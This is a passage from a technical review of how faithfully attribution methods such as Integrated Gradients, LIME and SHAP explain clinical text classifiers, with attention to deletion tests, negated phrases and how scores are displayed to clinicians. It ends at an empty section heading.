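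Miok and colleagues demonstrated the problem with their model for predicting long hospital stays. They truncated the discharge summaries to 1,024 tokens and explained the predictions with LIME. For 20 summaries, they removed the ten highest-ranked tokens one at a time:

- The first one or two removals usually caused a sharp drop in confidence.
- After three or four, the curve levelled off, and further removals made little difference.
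- Removing random tokens caused a weaker and more gradual decline.

The curves suggest that only a few of the tokens in LIME's top-ten lists were influential. Many of the 200 tokens in these lists were underscores, numbers or common words. Miok and colleagues count "no" among the uninformative words, but warn that filtering can discard words that have meaning only as part of a phrase.

Next, they wrote a short note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease who came to hospital with chest pain. LIME generated 500 versions with random words missing. The model predicted a long stay with a probability above 0.75 for 86 of them (17.2%). One scored 0.778 although it had lost most of its grammar and key facts, such as her shortness of breath. Some of the 86 had only ten tokens.

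This is good evidence that a classifier can be confident about broken text, but it comes from a single invented note. The model was trained on patients with kidney stones, so a note about chest pain was unusual for it even before the deletions. Miok and colleagues do not report the probability for the intact note. Some of the confidence may also have been reasonable, because the remaining words included "chronic disease" and "nitroglycerin", a heart drug.

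Integrated Gradients does not delete words to compute its scores, so the demonstration does not apply to it directly. However, the blends of baseline and input along its path are also unlike real notes, and any test that checks its scores by deleting words has the same weakness as LIME.

Deletion tests may also favour methods that work by deletion. Hase and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with a search that tries many sets of words and keeps the best-scoring one. When the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 88 points and Integrated Gradients reached 34. The gap shows that Integrated Gradients does not find the most damaging set of words to delete, but it is weaker evidence that the Integrated Gradients scores are wrong, because the search directly optimised the measure.

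### Masking, rewriting and normalising

One reply to the objection is to remove words in a less disruptive way. Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two datasets, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured how much accuracy fell. They took a smaller drop as a sign that the altered text was closer to the model's training data.

| Way of removing a token | Result |
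|---|---|
| Replace it with [MASK] | Among the two best |
| Set its attention mask to 0 | Among the two best |
| Cut it out of the text | Up to 4.7 points worse than the best |
| Replace its embedding with zeros | Up to 10.5 points worse |
| Average over words suggested by a language model | Often more than 10 points worse |

Changing the attention mask also keeps the other tokens in their places. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses it for this reason and masks at most 20% of the tokens. Masking less text is sensible because Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde warn that their results with half of the tokens masked may partly reflect the unfamiliar input. A single phrase is usually a small part of a clinical note, so this problem affects joint deletion effects less than the part of a deletion curve where most of the text has been deleted.

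Because a [MASK] replacement can favour a [MASK] baseline, a developer comparing baselines should repeat the test with another replacement.

Masked text can be made familiar to a classifier through training. Hase and colleagues did this by adding a copy of every training text with most of its tokens removed. Accuracy improved by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing tokens and fell by an average of 0.7 points on intact texts. The comprehensiveness that a random search could achieve fell on every dataset, by up to 24 points, which suggests that unfamiliar text had inflated the earlier results. Results obtained this way apply only to the retrained classifier, and Hase and colleagues cannot guarantee that the added training removes all influence of the random initialisation.

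*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* includes this requirement in its definition of faithfulness. Scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, and the changed inputs must be valid for the model. For a clinical report, this means naming the edits, such as "replacing up to ten tokens with [MASK]", along with the result.

Natural rewrites avoid masks by swapping phrases that radiologists write, such as "small pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax". But somebody has to write or check each edit, which limits the number of tests, and many phrases have no neutral substitute. Software can suggest replacements, but they may introduce new evidence, such as "pneumonia" in place of "pneumothorax". Sampling and Occlusion uses a language model to replace the words around a phrase. According to Stremmel and colleagues, a good language model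 tends to produce words similar to the originals, so the context may hardly change.

Another option is to plant a rule in the training data so that the important tokens are known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial tokens to film reviews and online comments and trained models on a mix of altered and original texts. In one version, a token determined the label only if a second token was also present. In another, the order of two tokens determined the label. The models scored at least 99.7% on test texts with planted tokens, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%, so the first group must have relied on the planted tokens. A faithful attribution method should therefore rank those tokens highest.

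The version with two dependent tokens resembles a negator and the finding it negates. It lets a developer test, without deleting any words, whether an explanation method can find words that matter only together. Bastings and colleagues found that details such as the baseline, or the choice between logits and probabilities, could strongly affect the results. However, the test requires a specially trained model, and a method that finds a simple planted rule may still score real negation incorrectly.

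Normalised metrics address a different problem, which is that models differ in the AOPC they allow. Edin and colleagues compare two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other. The correct scores are simply the weights, but removing the inputs in the correct order gives different results:

| | Drops after 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | AOPC | Lowest possible AOPC |
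|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence spread over inputs | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Evidence concentrated | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Both explanations are perfect, yet one looks better because its model relies on fewer inputs. The correction places each result between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

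Both explanations then score 1. (The paper's printed formula subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but its algorithm subtracts the lowest, as here.) In tests with real language models, the highest possible value was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so an AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but far below it for the second.

Normalisation often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but rarely changed how explanation methods ranked within one model. A developer comparing baselines on a single classifier can therefore usually skip normalisation. It is more useful when a hospital compares classifiers or wants to know how close a result is to the best possible one.

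Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. Trying every order of N tokens takes N! evaluations, so Edin and colleagues use an approximate search that keeps only the most promising orders. The search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text on a powerful GPU, and one news dataset needed a search 200 times as wide as the other datasets did. Treating phrases as units would reduce the computation, because the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of units. Normalisation doesn't solve the problem of unnatural text, because the search for the limits itself depends on the model's outputs for thousands of masked notes.

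## What faithfulness tests on medical text models have found

Several groups have run deletion tests on medical models explained with Integrated Gradients. When they compared it with a random ranking, Integrated Gradients usually did better. Much less evidence supports the scores it gives to tokens that count against a prediction, which often include negators such as "no". Attribution methods also frequently disagree about individual words.

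### A tie between methods that disagree

Zhou and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with SHAP on 200 research papers, using their BioLinkBERT classifier for methodological rigour. SHAP estimates each token's contribution by masking many combinations of tokens and running the model on each. Their version works with groups of tokens and needed only 86 runs for a 512-token text. They deliberately included many difficult papers, so the classifier's accuracy was 70.5% on this sample, compared with 87.9% on its validation data.

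The papers contained 80,901 tokens. The table gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) for the probability of "rigorous", where higher is better.

| Tokens masked | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scores | 0.326 | 0.277 |
| Negative scores | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| Both groups combined | 0.225 | 0.222 |

The combined results were practically equal, and they barely changed when the researchers kept only the 141 papers that the classifier labeled correctly. But the correlation between the two methods' token scores was only 0.367, and the rank correlation was 0.275.

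Integrated Gradients and SHAP tie partly because the combined figure weights each group of tokens by its size. The results imply that roughly 66% of tokens had positive scores under Integrated Gradients and 77% under SHAP. Integrated Gradients did better on positive tokens but had fewer of them. If SHAP had also given 66% of tokens positive scores, its combined result would have been about 0.20.

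The metric is also insensitive to the order of unimportant tokens. Suppose both methods rank the same five decisive tokens first in a 400-token paper, but rank the other 395 in unrelated orders. Their deletion curves would be almost identical, but their rank correlation would be about 0.04.

Words that work together can produce a tie even when the methods disagree about the most important word. Take an invented model that outputs 0.9 if a text contains both "randomized" and "blind", and 0.3 otherwise:

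| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "randomized" | 0.6 | 0 |
| Score for "blind" | 0 | 0.6 |
| Score for "patients" | 0 | 0 |
| Drop after masking 1, 2 and 3 words | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |

The two methods' deletion curves are identical, although the correlation between their scores is −0.5. Masking either of the two decisive words has the full effect, so the test cannot show which method is better.

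If a display merged "randomized" and "blind" into one unit, both methods would score it 0.6. A negator and its finding also work together, so attribution methods may agree better on negation-aware phrases than on tokens. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, because they scored subword pieces without merging them into words or phrases.

### When masking itself shifts the output

Integrated Gradients and SHAP both did poorly on tokens with negative scores. Masking these tokens should have raised the probability of "rigorous", but the average rise was only 0.026 for Integrated Gradients and 0.037 for SHAP. The sample covered the whole probability range evenly, so the small rises cannot be explained by probabilities that were already near their maximum. SHAP had the same weakness without using the padding baseline, so that baseline's low output (11.7%) is not enough to explain it either.

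The researchers also had GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from 2024, choose which tokens to mask, look at the results and assign its own scores. The scores were close to useless, with combined AOPCs of 0.025 and 0.029 for two versions of the prompt. With the first prompt, masking the tokens with positive scores lowered the probability of "rigorous" by 0.045 on average, and masking those with negative scores also lowered it, by 0.021.

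Masking therefore seems to push this classifier somewhat towards "not rigorous", whichever tokens it removes. Such a drift would inflate the results for positive tokens and hide part of the effect of negative ones. It is probably too small to explain the whole gap between 0.326 and 0.026. Masking random tokens would measure the drift directly, but the researchers do not report doing this.

Masking may have pushed the output towards the diagnosis in Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's study of dementia. They trained three versions of BERT on transcripts of spoken language and tested them on 48 descriptions of a standard drawing, the Cookie Theft picture. Half of the speakers had dementia. One version adds a prompt that ends with "Patient has diagnosis [MASK]" and bases its answer on the words the model predicts there. The other two are ordinary classifiers that use the [CLS] position, one with the same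 prompt and one without.

The prompt-based model had an accuracy of 0.83 and the other two had 0.81, a difference of about one transcript. All results are averages over five training runs. The researchers used Integrated Gradients to explain the probability of dementia, but the article and its appendices don't specify the baseline or the number of steps.

The table shows how far masking the tokens with the highest positive scores lowered this probability. The ± figures are standard deviations across the training runs.

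| Model | 5% of tokens masked | 20% masked | 50% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | 0.008 ± 0.016 | 0.006 ± 0.013 | −0.032 ± 0.014 |
| Classifier with prompt | 0.030 ± 0.028 | 0.043 ± 0.041 | 0.026 ± 0.044 |
| Classifier without prompt | 0.026 ± 0.029 | 0.014 ± 0.033 | 0.007 ± 0.028 |

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde conclude that the scores are less faithful for the prompt-based model than for the two classifiers. The deletion results support this only weakly, because the effects are small for all three models and six of the nine are smaller than their standard deviations.

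The insertion test shows a clearer difference. Restoring the top half of the tokens raised the probability of dementia by 0.12 for both classifiers and lowered it by 0.09 for the prompt-based model. However, the appendix defines insertion and deletion identically, as a comparison between the full transcript and the transcript without the selected tokens, so the two tests should give the same results. Because they don't, the insertion test must have used some other text, and its results are hard to interpret.

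The deletion effects may be small partly because half of the transcripts came from healthy people. If the model already gives a transcript a low probability of dementia, masking words that suggest dementia cannot lower that probability much. Measuring the change in logits rather than probabilities would have reduced this problem.

If masking words generally makes the models more likely to predict dementia, this could also have hidden the effect of the positive tokens. When the researchers masked the half of the tokens with the largest absolute scores, the probability of dementia rose by 0.18 for the prompt-based model, 0.33 for the classifier without the prompt and 0.39 for the classifier with it. They suggest that many of these tokens counted against dementia. But the models may also give a higher probability of dementia to any transcript with many missing words, perhaps because it resembles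 impaired speech. Masking positive tokens would then have two opposing effects, and a small net change would not show that the scores were wrong. Here too, masking random tokens for comparison would help to distinguish these explanations.

The study does show that good predictions do not guarantee informative word scores. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the prompt-based model's final vector at the [MASK] position, and it recovered the diagnosis with an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.76 for the [CLS] position. The [MASK] vector therefore contained information about the diagnosis, but the researchers could not reliably trace that information to particular words.

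### Disagreement about individual words

The words with the highest average scores in the prompt-based dementia model were mostly tied to the picture-description task, such as "reach" and "cookies", or common in any conversation, such as "something" and "well". The words that counted most strongly against dementia included "okay", "curtains", the filler "uh" and the transcription code "xx". Fillers can be a sign of cognitive impairment, so the negative score for "uh" is hard to interpret clinically.

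"No" was among the ten words with the most positive scores, with an average of 0.063. That average combines all nine uses of the word in the test transcripts, regardless of what the speaker was negating, so it cannot show how the model handles negation.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde repeated the analysis with SHAP. Of the 20 words with the most positive or most negative average scores under Integrated Gradients, only 11 had the same sign under SHAP, and about 10 would be expected to match by chance. "Cookies" scored +0.113 with Integrated Gradients and −0.023 with SHAP. SHAP also gave "reach" a positive score and "reaching" a negative one.

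Some of this disagreement may come from differences between training runs. The Integrated Gradients scores are averages over five runs, whereas the SHAP scores come from one. The score for "cookies" had a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs, so its sign could easily differ from one run to another. Comparing both methods on the same run would separate this variation from differences between the methods.

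Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, treat disagreement between methods as an obstacle to clinical use. They train a network to combine the scores of six methods, but their measures favor stability and do not test deletion.

Explanations can also differ because the models differ. In *Explainability for NLP in Pharmacovigilance*, Dürlich, Bergman and colleagues (2025) compared four models that flag serious reports of side effects for the Swedish Medical Products Agency, three of them BERT models and one a small GPT model for Swedish. They used Integrated Gradients with 100 steps and a baseline of [MASK] tokens for the BERT models and unknown-word tokens for the GPT model. They summed subword scores to get word scores, then averaged these over 2,997 reports.

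The models were all 81–83% accurate, but their word rankings agreed only moderately. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was between 0.22 and 0.34 for each pair of models, and between 0.35 and 0.49 for terms that the agency's assessors use to find serious reports. Ten training runs of one BERT model agreed much more closely with each other than with the other models, so chance differences in training are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

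The models may have reached similar accuracy by relying on different words, in which case the disagreement would be faithful, or the disagreement could come from the attribution method. Dürlich and colleagues repeated the comparison with Expected Gradients, a related method that uses real reports as baselines, and τ fell to between 0.07 and 0.10, so the choice of baseline affects how similar two models appear to be. They did not run a deletion test, so their results do not show which set of scores better reflects what the models do.

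The scores did help uncover labelling errors. The researchers found few words with unusual scores in misclassified reports and began to suspect the labels. An assessor re-examined 345 of the reports and changed more than half of their labels. Low faithfulness would have mattered less here, because a person checked each report before changing its label.

### Methods that outperformed Integrated Gradients

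In *Explaining care need assessment surveys* (2025), Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues fine-tuned a German medical BERT model to predict three levels of need from a dataset of 72,680 applications for long-term care benefits. To compare explanations, they removed the highest-scoring tokens and measured how quickly the model's F1 score fell.

Layer-wise relevance propagation caused by far the sharpest fall, followed by Integrated Gradients. Relevance propagation passes the model's output backwards, dividing it among the neurons of each layer so that the total stays the same. It does not need a baseline input or a path from one. Şerbetci and colleagues describe the baseline of Integrated Gradients only as "typically zero embeddings or padding tokens" and do not give the number of steps. An unsuitable baseline or too few steps could therefore account for some of the gap, which they show only in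 a graph.

They also combined the scores from many applications into one ranking for the whole dataset. In a deletion test on 500 texts, the ranking from Integrated Gradients performed about as well as a random one. One of the researchers then judged whether the top phrases belonged to the area of care that the method had assigned them to, such as mobility or self-care. The assignments were correct for 87% of the phrases from Integrated Gradients and 86% of those from relevance propagation. An expert who saw only the phrases would have had no reason to suspect the ranking's poor result in the deletion test.

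Another option is to combine gradients with attention weights, which determine how much information each position takes from the others. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) studied a model that assigns billing codes to discharge summaries and found that attention weights often highlighted punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits. Such tokens made up 32% of the tokens in the test summaries but only 6% of those in passages that experts had marked as evidence for a code.

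Their method, AttInGrad, multiplies a token's attention weight by the size of its gradient-times-input score, so a token ranks highly only if both are large. They tested it on 61 summaries with ten training runs per model. In the table, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are fractions of the original probability, averaged over removing or keeping up to 100 tokens. The last column measures agreement with the experts' passages, as evidence of plausibility.

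| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Overlap with experts (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.74 | 0.19 | 31.9 |
| Gradient times input | 0.75 | 0.17 | 31.6 |
| Attention | 0.82 | 0.29 | 36.6 |
| AttInGrad | 0.86 | 0.22 | 41.5 |

Integrated Gradients was far better than random but no better than gradient times input, which needs only one gradient calculation. AttInGrad had the highest comprehensiveness and the best agreement with the experts, but Integrated Gradients had slightly better sufficiency.

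These results provide little information about negation. Edin and colleagues combined each token's scores using the L2 norm, so neither AttInGrad nor their version of Integrated Gradients shows whether a word raised or lowered the output. Their metrics also count any rise in probability as zero. If removing "no" from "no pneumothorax" made the code for pneumothorax more likely, the metrics would register no effect from "no".

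GIM, a different method introduced in 2025, adjusts gradients to correct for a problem with attention weights. The weights must add up to 1, so when one falls, others rise and can compensate for the loss. As a result, the unadjusted gradient understates the importance of the weight that fell.

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested GIM on hospital records of diagnosis codes and laboratory results. They trained three models on each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Integrated Gradients, with 50 steps, did better than GIM in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and better than a random ranking in all nine. GIM did worse than the random ranking in two.

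A method that weights attention by its gradients, which Chefer and colleagues introduced in 2021, did better still. It beat Integrated Gradients in four of the six combinations where the model used attention, and it ran about 15 times faster. These counts don't reflect the size of each win. Fan and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to clinical notes. GIM, for example, had done well on language models.

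A developer who only needs to find the most influential words in a note therefore has good reason to try relevance propagation or a combination of attention and gradients. Showing whether a phrase counts for or against a finding also requires a method that keeps the sign of each word's score, which rules out AttInGrad as published.

### Evidence on negated phrases

There appears to be no published test that compares the scores of negation-aware phrases with their joint deletion effects on a clinical text model. The studies in this section scored and removed other units:

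| Study | Unit with a score | Unit removed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Subword piece | Subword piece |
| Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde | Token | Token |
| Edin and colleagues | Token | Token |
| Şerbetci and colleagues | One to three neighbouring words | Token |
| Dürlich and colleagues | Word | None |
| Fan and colleagues | Item in a health record | Item in a health record |

The ten-token blocks that Stremmel and colleagues masked in discharge summaries were longer, but their boundaries ignored negation.

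The Swedish study includes scores for one negated phrase, "reaction not treated", which comes from the agency's reporting form. When Dürlich and colleagues added up its word scores, the phrase usually counted towards "not serious" in two models. This would make medical sense if untreated reactions tend to be mild, but the phrase also occurs almost only in reports from consumers, so the models may have learned to associate it with the person reporting. All four models also missed a larger share of serious reports from consumers than from healthcare workers. Replacing the phrase with "reaction treated" would show how much the negation itself affects the predictions.

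The scoring rule in the care-needs study can separate a negator from the finding it negates. Şerbetci and colleagues gave each phrase the average score of its words, so no phrase could score higher than its highest-scoring word. If "not" scores 0.6 and "mobile" scores 0.2, "not mobile" scores 0.4 and ranks below "not" alone, whereas a sum would give the phrase 0.8. Their ranking across the whole dataset also favours frequent expressions, and "not" is more frequent than any phrase that contains it.

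This may help explain one of their results. They used relevance propagation to study applications that the model had placed in the highest of the three levels of care need but that belonged in the middle one. The highest-ranked phrase, in translation, was the single word "not", which occurred 1,886 times. A reader can tell from this that negation contributed to these errors, but not which abilities or symptoms the writers had negated.

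The closest evidence on joint effects comes from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), an audit of seven models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. In one test, a planted rule made the correct answer depend on two features together (AND) or on either one (OR). Delaunay measured interactions with a SHAP-based method, using either probabilities or log-odds, which are the same as logits for a yes-or-no question. When probabilities were close to 0 or 1, log-odds recovered OR rules more reliably, but probabilities did better for AND rules.

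A negator and its finding resemble an AND rule, because "no" should affect the pneumothorax score only when "pneumothorax" is also present. Delaunay's result doesn't mean that probabilities are the better scale for measuring negation, since they can also produce an interaction where the model simply adds up evidence. Suppose that a model starts at a logit of 0 and that "no" and "pneumothorax" each lower it by 2, whether or not the other word is present:

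| Words present | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| Only "no" | −2 | 0.119 |
| Only "pneumothorax" | −2 | 0.119 |
| Both | −4 | 0.018 |

The four-run calculation gives an interaction of −4 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 0 in logits, but 0.018 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.500 = 0.28 in probabilities. A developer who used probabilities could wrongly conclude that this model had combined the two words, when it treats "no" as evidence against a pneumothorax wherever the word appears.

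## Showing the scores to clinicians and recording how they were made

A discharge summary can produce hundreds of word and phrase scores, so software usually filters, rescales and colours them before a clinician sees them. A deletion test on the raw scores does not cover these steps, even though they can remove evidence that the clinician needs.

### What filtering and rescaling hide

Stopword filters remove common words such as "of" and "the", which rarely mean much on their own. General-purpose lists are risky for clinical notes because they can include negators. SpaCy's English list includes "no", "not" and "without", so filtering with it removes more negators than the short-word filters that delete "no".

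Top-k lists show only the k highest-ranked words. If the ranking starts with the most positive score, strong evidence against the prediction never appears. Ranking by absolute size avoids this, but it can still mislead when many small scores add up. Suppose one word in a summary scores +0.8 and forty others score −0.05 each. The list would start with +0.8, although the 41 words together lowered the output by 1.2. A line with the total score of the omitted words would reveal this.

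A list that combines many texts also depends on how often a word must occur to be included. Among tokens that occurred at least ten times in Zhou and colleagues' 200 papers, study-design words such as "cohort" and "blind" ranked highly under Integrated Gradients. When they included tokens that occurred only once, years and research topics also ranked highly. They listed the ten most important positive and negative tokens separately, which keeps both directions visible.

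Rescaling each note's scores by the largest one gives the top word in every note the strongest colour, whether it scored 3 or 0.04. A clinician then cannot use the colours to compare two notes, or to tell a note with one decisive word from a note in which no word mattered much.

Removing negative scores hides every word that lowered the model's output for its prediction. If the model predicts a pneumothorax, the clinician sees only the words that raised that output.

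### The Padova code applied to a short note

The display code in Aghababaei's thesis combines sign removal with rescaling. It colours words for social scientists who study agency, and it changes the word scores in four steps:

1. Subtract the total of the scores from the model's output, and spread this gap evenly over all the words.
2. Group negations.
3. Set every score to 0 if its sign differs from that of the output.
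4. Rescale the remaining scores so that the largest equals the output.

Consider an invented note with evidence on both sides:

> Chest tube in place, no pneumothorax.

Suppose the classifier wrongly predicts "pneumothorax present" with a logit of 0.60, or a probability of 0.65. The baseline logit is 0.40, so the scores add up to 0.20. Suppose also that the parser recognises "no" as a negation.

| | Raw score | Gap spread | Negation grouped | Opposing scores removed | Rescaled |
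|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | +0.30 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.32 |
| tube | +0.60 | +0.65 | +0.65 | +0.65 | +0.60 |
| in | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| place | +0.02 | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.06 |
| , | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| no | −0.90 | −0.85 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| pneumothorax | +0.20 | +0.25 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| . | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
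| Total | +0.20 | +0.60 | 0.00 | +1.20 | +1.11 |

In the raw scores, "chest tube" counts 0.90 towards a pneumothorax and "no pneumothorax" counts 0.70 against it. The final column no longer shows the evidence against. Aghababaei and colleagues describe two further filters, which remove the colour from punctuation and from words with below-average scores. With those filters, only "chest tube" would still be coloured.

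The words "no pneumothorax" lowered the classifier's output, but not by enough to change the answer. A clinician can still read them in the note, but would probably conclude that the classifier had ignored them. Ignoring them would be a different fault, and a developer would look for a different remedy.

The result is worse if the parser misses the negation, which spaCy's usual label for "no" would cause. The code then removes "no" but leaves "pneumothorax" with a final score of +0.23, so the display shows the word as evidence of pneumothorax even though the condition was ruled out.

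Spreading the gap hides the role of the baseline. The model's output on the baseline already accounts for two-thirds of the final logit (0.40 of 0.60), but the code adds it to the words' scores. This changes the sign of the score for "in". The even split has no basis in the model's gradients, and each word's share depends on how many words and punctuation marks the note has. The effect is smaller in the Padova model because its output on the zero baseline is close to 0.

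The thesis says that spreading the gap makes the scores match the output exactly, but the later steps undo this. The displayed scores add up to 1.11, nearly twice the output.

Aghababaei removes opposing scores to make the display clearer and to stop readers from overinterpreting "contextual noise". In the thesis's example, "This person is far from being lazy!", the words "person" and "lazy" have negative scores although the sentence expresses positive agency. Removing both scores treats them as the same kind of error. The score for "person" may well be noise, but "lazy" does suggest low agency, and its score may reflect the model's response to the word before "far from" reversed its meaning.

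### Comparing the scores with human highlights

The Padova group also compared its scores with passages that people had highlighted. Native English speakers wrote 802 texts of 100–125 words to persuade others to act on an issue such as climate change, and highlighted the fragments they thought most effective. Another 2,347 people did the same highlighting task, with at least two for each text. The group expected the highlights to contain the words that contributed most to the model's agency score.

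For each sentence with some highlighting, they added up the scores of the highlighted words and compared the sum with the highest total that the same number of words could reach. Even the shortest highlights scored more than 40% of that maximum. Random words scored about 40% as much as short highlights, or roughly 16% of the maximum. The exact meaning of these figures is uncertain because the article describes the maximum as the sum of the strongest scores, while the thesis requires the words to be next to each other.

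This overlap is evidence of plausibility only, because the comparison did not test whether the model's output would change without the highlighted words.

The researchers also set opposing scores to 0 before making the comparison, so a highlighted word that lowered the agency score did not reduce the highlight's total. The comparison therefore could not detect words that the model scored in the opposite direction from people.

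Aghababaei also treats mismatches leniently. In "If we all work together, we can make a difference!", an annotator highlighted only the second half, although "work together" had high scores. Aghababaei attributes this to people's preference for cohesive phrases, not to a flaw in Integrated Gradients. This may be correct, but if only agreement counts as evidence about the scores, the test cannot show that the scores are wrong.

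Three psychologists judged the coloured displays. They found wrongly marked passages in 20% of 178 texts, and their ratings were worse for longer texts and for weaker agency scores. Two of them agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.63 to 0.66), but the third agreed only weakly with either (0.21 to 0.30). The researchers had excluded 22 of the original 200 texts because at least one psychologist thought the model had the direction of agency wrong. Excluding them is reasonable for a test of the explanations alone, but a hospital also needs to know how clinicians interpret a display when the prediction is wrong.

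### What clinicians preferred

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians in the United States, 78% of them nurses and 9% physicians. The clinicians saw explanations, produced by four methods, of a BERT model that predicts death in hospital from admission notes. Integrated Gradients was not one of the four.

| Explanation | What clinicians saw | Ranked first by | Feedback |
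|---|---|---|---|
| Written rationales | The main reasons for and against the prediction, written by GPT-4 | 15 | 16 found them intuitive and 15 accurate |
| LIME | Words in two colours, one for each outcome | 12 | 14 said the words matched their own thinking |
| Attention highlights | The top 30% of words, in one colour | 0 | 21 said the highlighted words had little relevance |
| Similar patients | Three past patients with the predicted outcome | Not reported | 7 found them clinically helpful; 14 wanted better quality |

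Attention highlights on words such as "of" and "with" annoyed several clinicians, which is a good argument for some filtering. They generally wanted more information, including highlights on a larger share of the words.

The two most popular formats both showed evidence for and against the outcome. This suggests that clinicians can cope with opposing evidence, but the formats differed in many other ways, so clinicians may have preferred them for other reasons. Nine clinicians liked the simplicity of the single colour in the attention display.

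Clinicians' preference is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because GPT-4 wrote its rationales from the note and the prediction, without access to the classifier's computation. Each clinician saw only one example of each method, and Hou and Wang had first checked that the examples contained nothing obviously wrong or irrelevant. The survey therefore could not show which format helps clinicians notice a bad explanation.

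A later study included Integrated Gradients, but with vital signs and laboratory results instead of notes. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) recruited 39 nurses and physicians for *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* and compared attribution scores with if-then rules and with counterfactuals, which show how a patient's values would have to change to alter the prediction. Attribution scores had the most significant positive effects on clinicians' trust in and understanding of the model. Nearly half of the clinicians preferred to see several types of explanation together.

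The model and an expert clinician both rated all five patients in the study as high risk. More trust in the model was appropriate in these cases, but it would be harmful if the model were wrong.

Brown and colleagues also showed only the five features with the largest absolute scores, plus any that the other explanations used. They rescaled each score to its distance from the average score, in standard deviations, which can reverse its sign. If the average score is +0.2, a measurement that raised the risk by 0.1 appears negative.

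### How readers judge coloured words

Even when a display shows accurate scores, people may misread them. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed people sentences with coloured words and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one of the words had been to the model. One of their experiments used Integrated Gradients scores and collected 9,000 ratings from 60 people. The ratings depended on the word's colour, but also on its length, frequency and rank within the sentence.

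In an earlier experiment with random scores, people rated short words lower than words of about eight letters with the same colour. Readers may therefore underestimate "no" even when its colour is as strong as that of the finding beside it. Replacing the colours with bars removed the effect of word length but not the effect of rank, so people still judged scores partly by comparison with the rest of the sentence.

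Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems to readers. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran a similar study with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. With random scores, a strongly coloured word could make the next word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, as in "New York", and less important if they did not. The pattern differed with real SHAP scores, but neighbours still had an effect. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should keep presenting scores word by word.

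Both studies tested members of the public and used colour scales that showed importance but not direction. The results support displaying "no pneumothorax" as one unit, but they do not show how clinicians would read positive and negative scores side by side.

### A display that keeps both signs

A safer display would start from the baseline output and list the phrases that raised or lowered it. For the chest-tube note, it might look like this (the deletion effects are also invented):

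| | Score | Joint deletion effect | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline output | +0.40 | | |
| Chest tube | +0.90 | +1.20 | |
| no pneumothorax | −0.70 | +0.30 | Signs disagree |
| Other words and punctuation | 0.00 | | |
| Output | +0.60 | | |

Unlike the Padova display, this one shows that the model had evidence both for and against its prediction. Clicking on "no pneumothorax" would show the score for each word, −0.90 for "no" and +0.20 for "pneumothorax". Bars should use the same scale for every note, so that a weak score always looks weak.

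The mark means the clinician should not rely on that phrase score until a developer has investigated it by editing the note. Clinicians would soon ignore a display full of warnings, so the software could mark a disagreement only when both numbers exceed a minimum size, such as 0.2 logits. Phrases with negative scores need this check most, since Zhou and colleagues found that masking negative tokens had little effect.

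Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, recommend that clinical dashboards show only highly relevant variables that clinicians can act on, and keep other information in the background or offer it as optional context. A busy ward may well need a short display. The software can shorten it by combining minor words into one line and hiding the parts of phrases until someone asks for them. It should apply the same minimum size for display to positive and negative scores, because a strong reason to doubt a prediction is highly relevant.

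Before using such a display, a hospital should test it on cases that include wrong predictions and compare how often clinicians notice the errors with and without the explanation. Asking clinicians whether they like the display is not enough, because they may like one that makes them too confident.

### What to record

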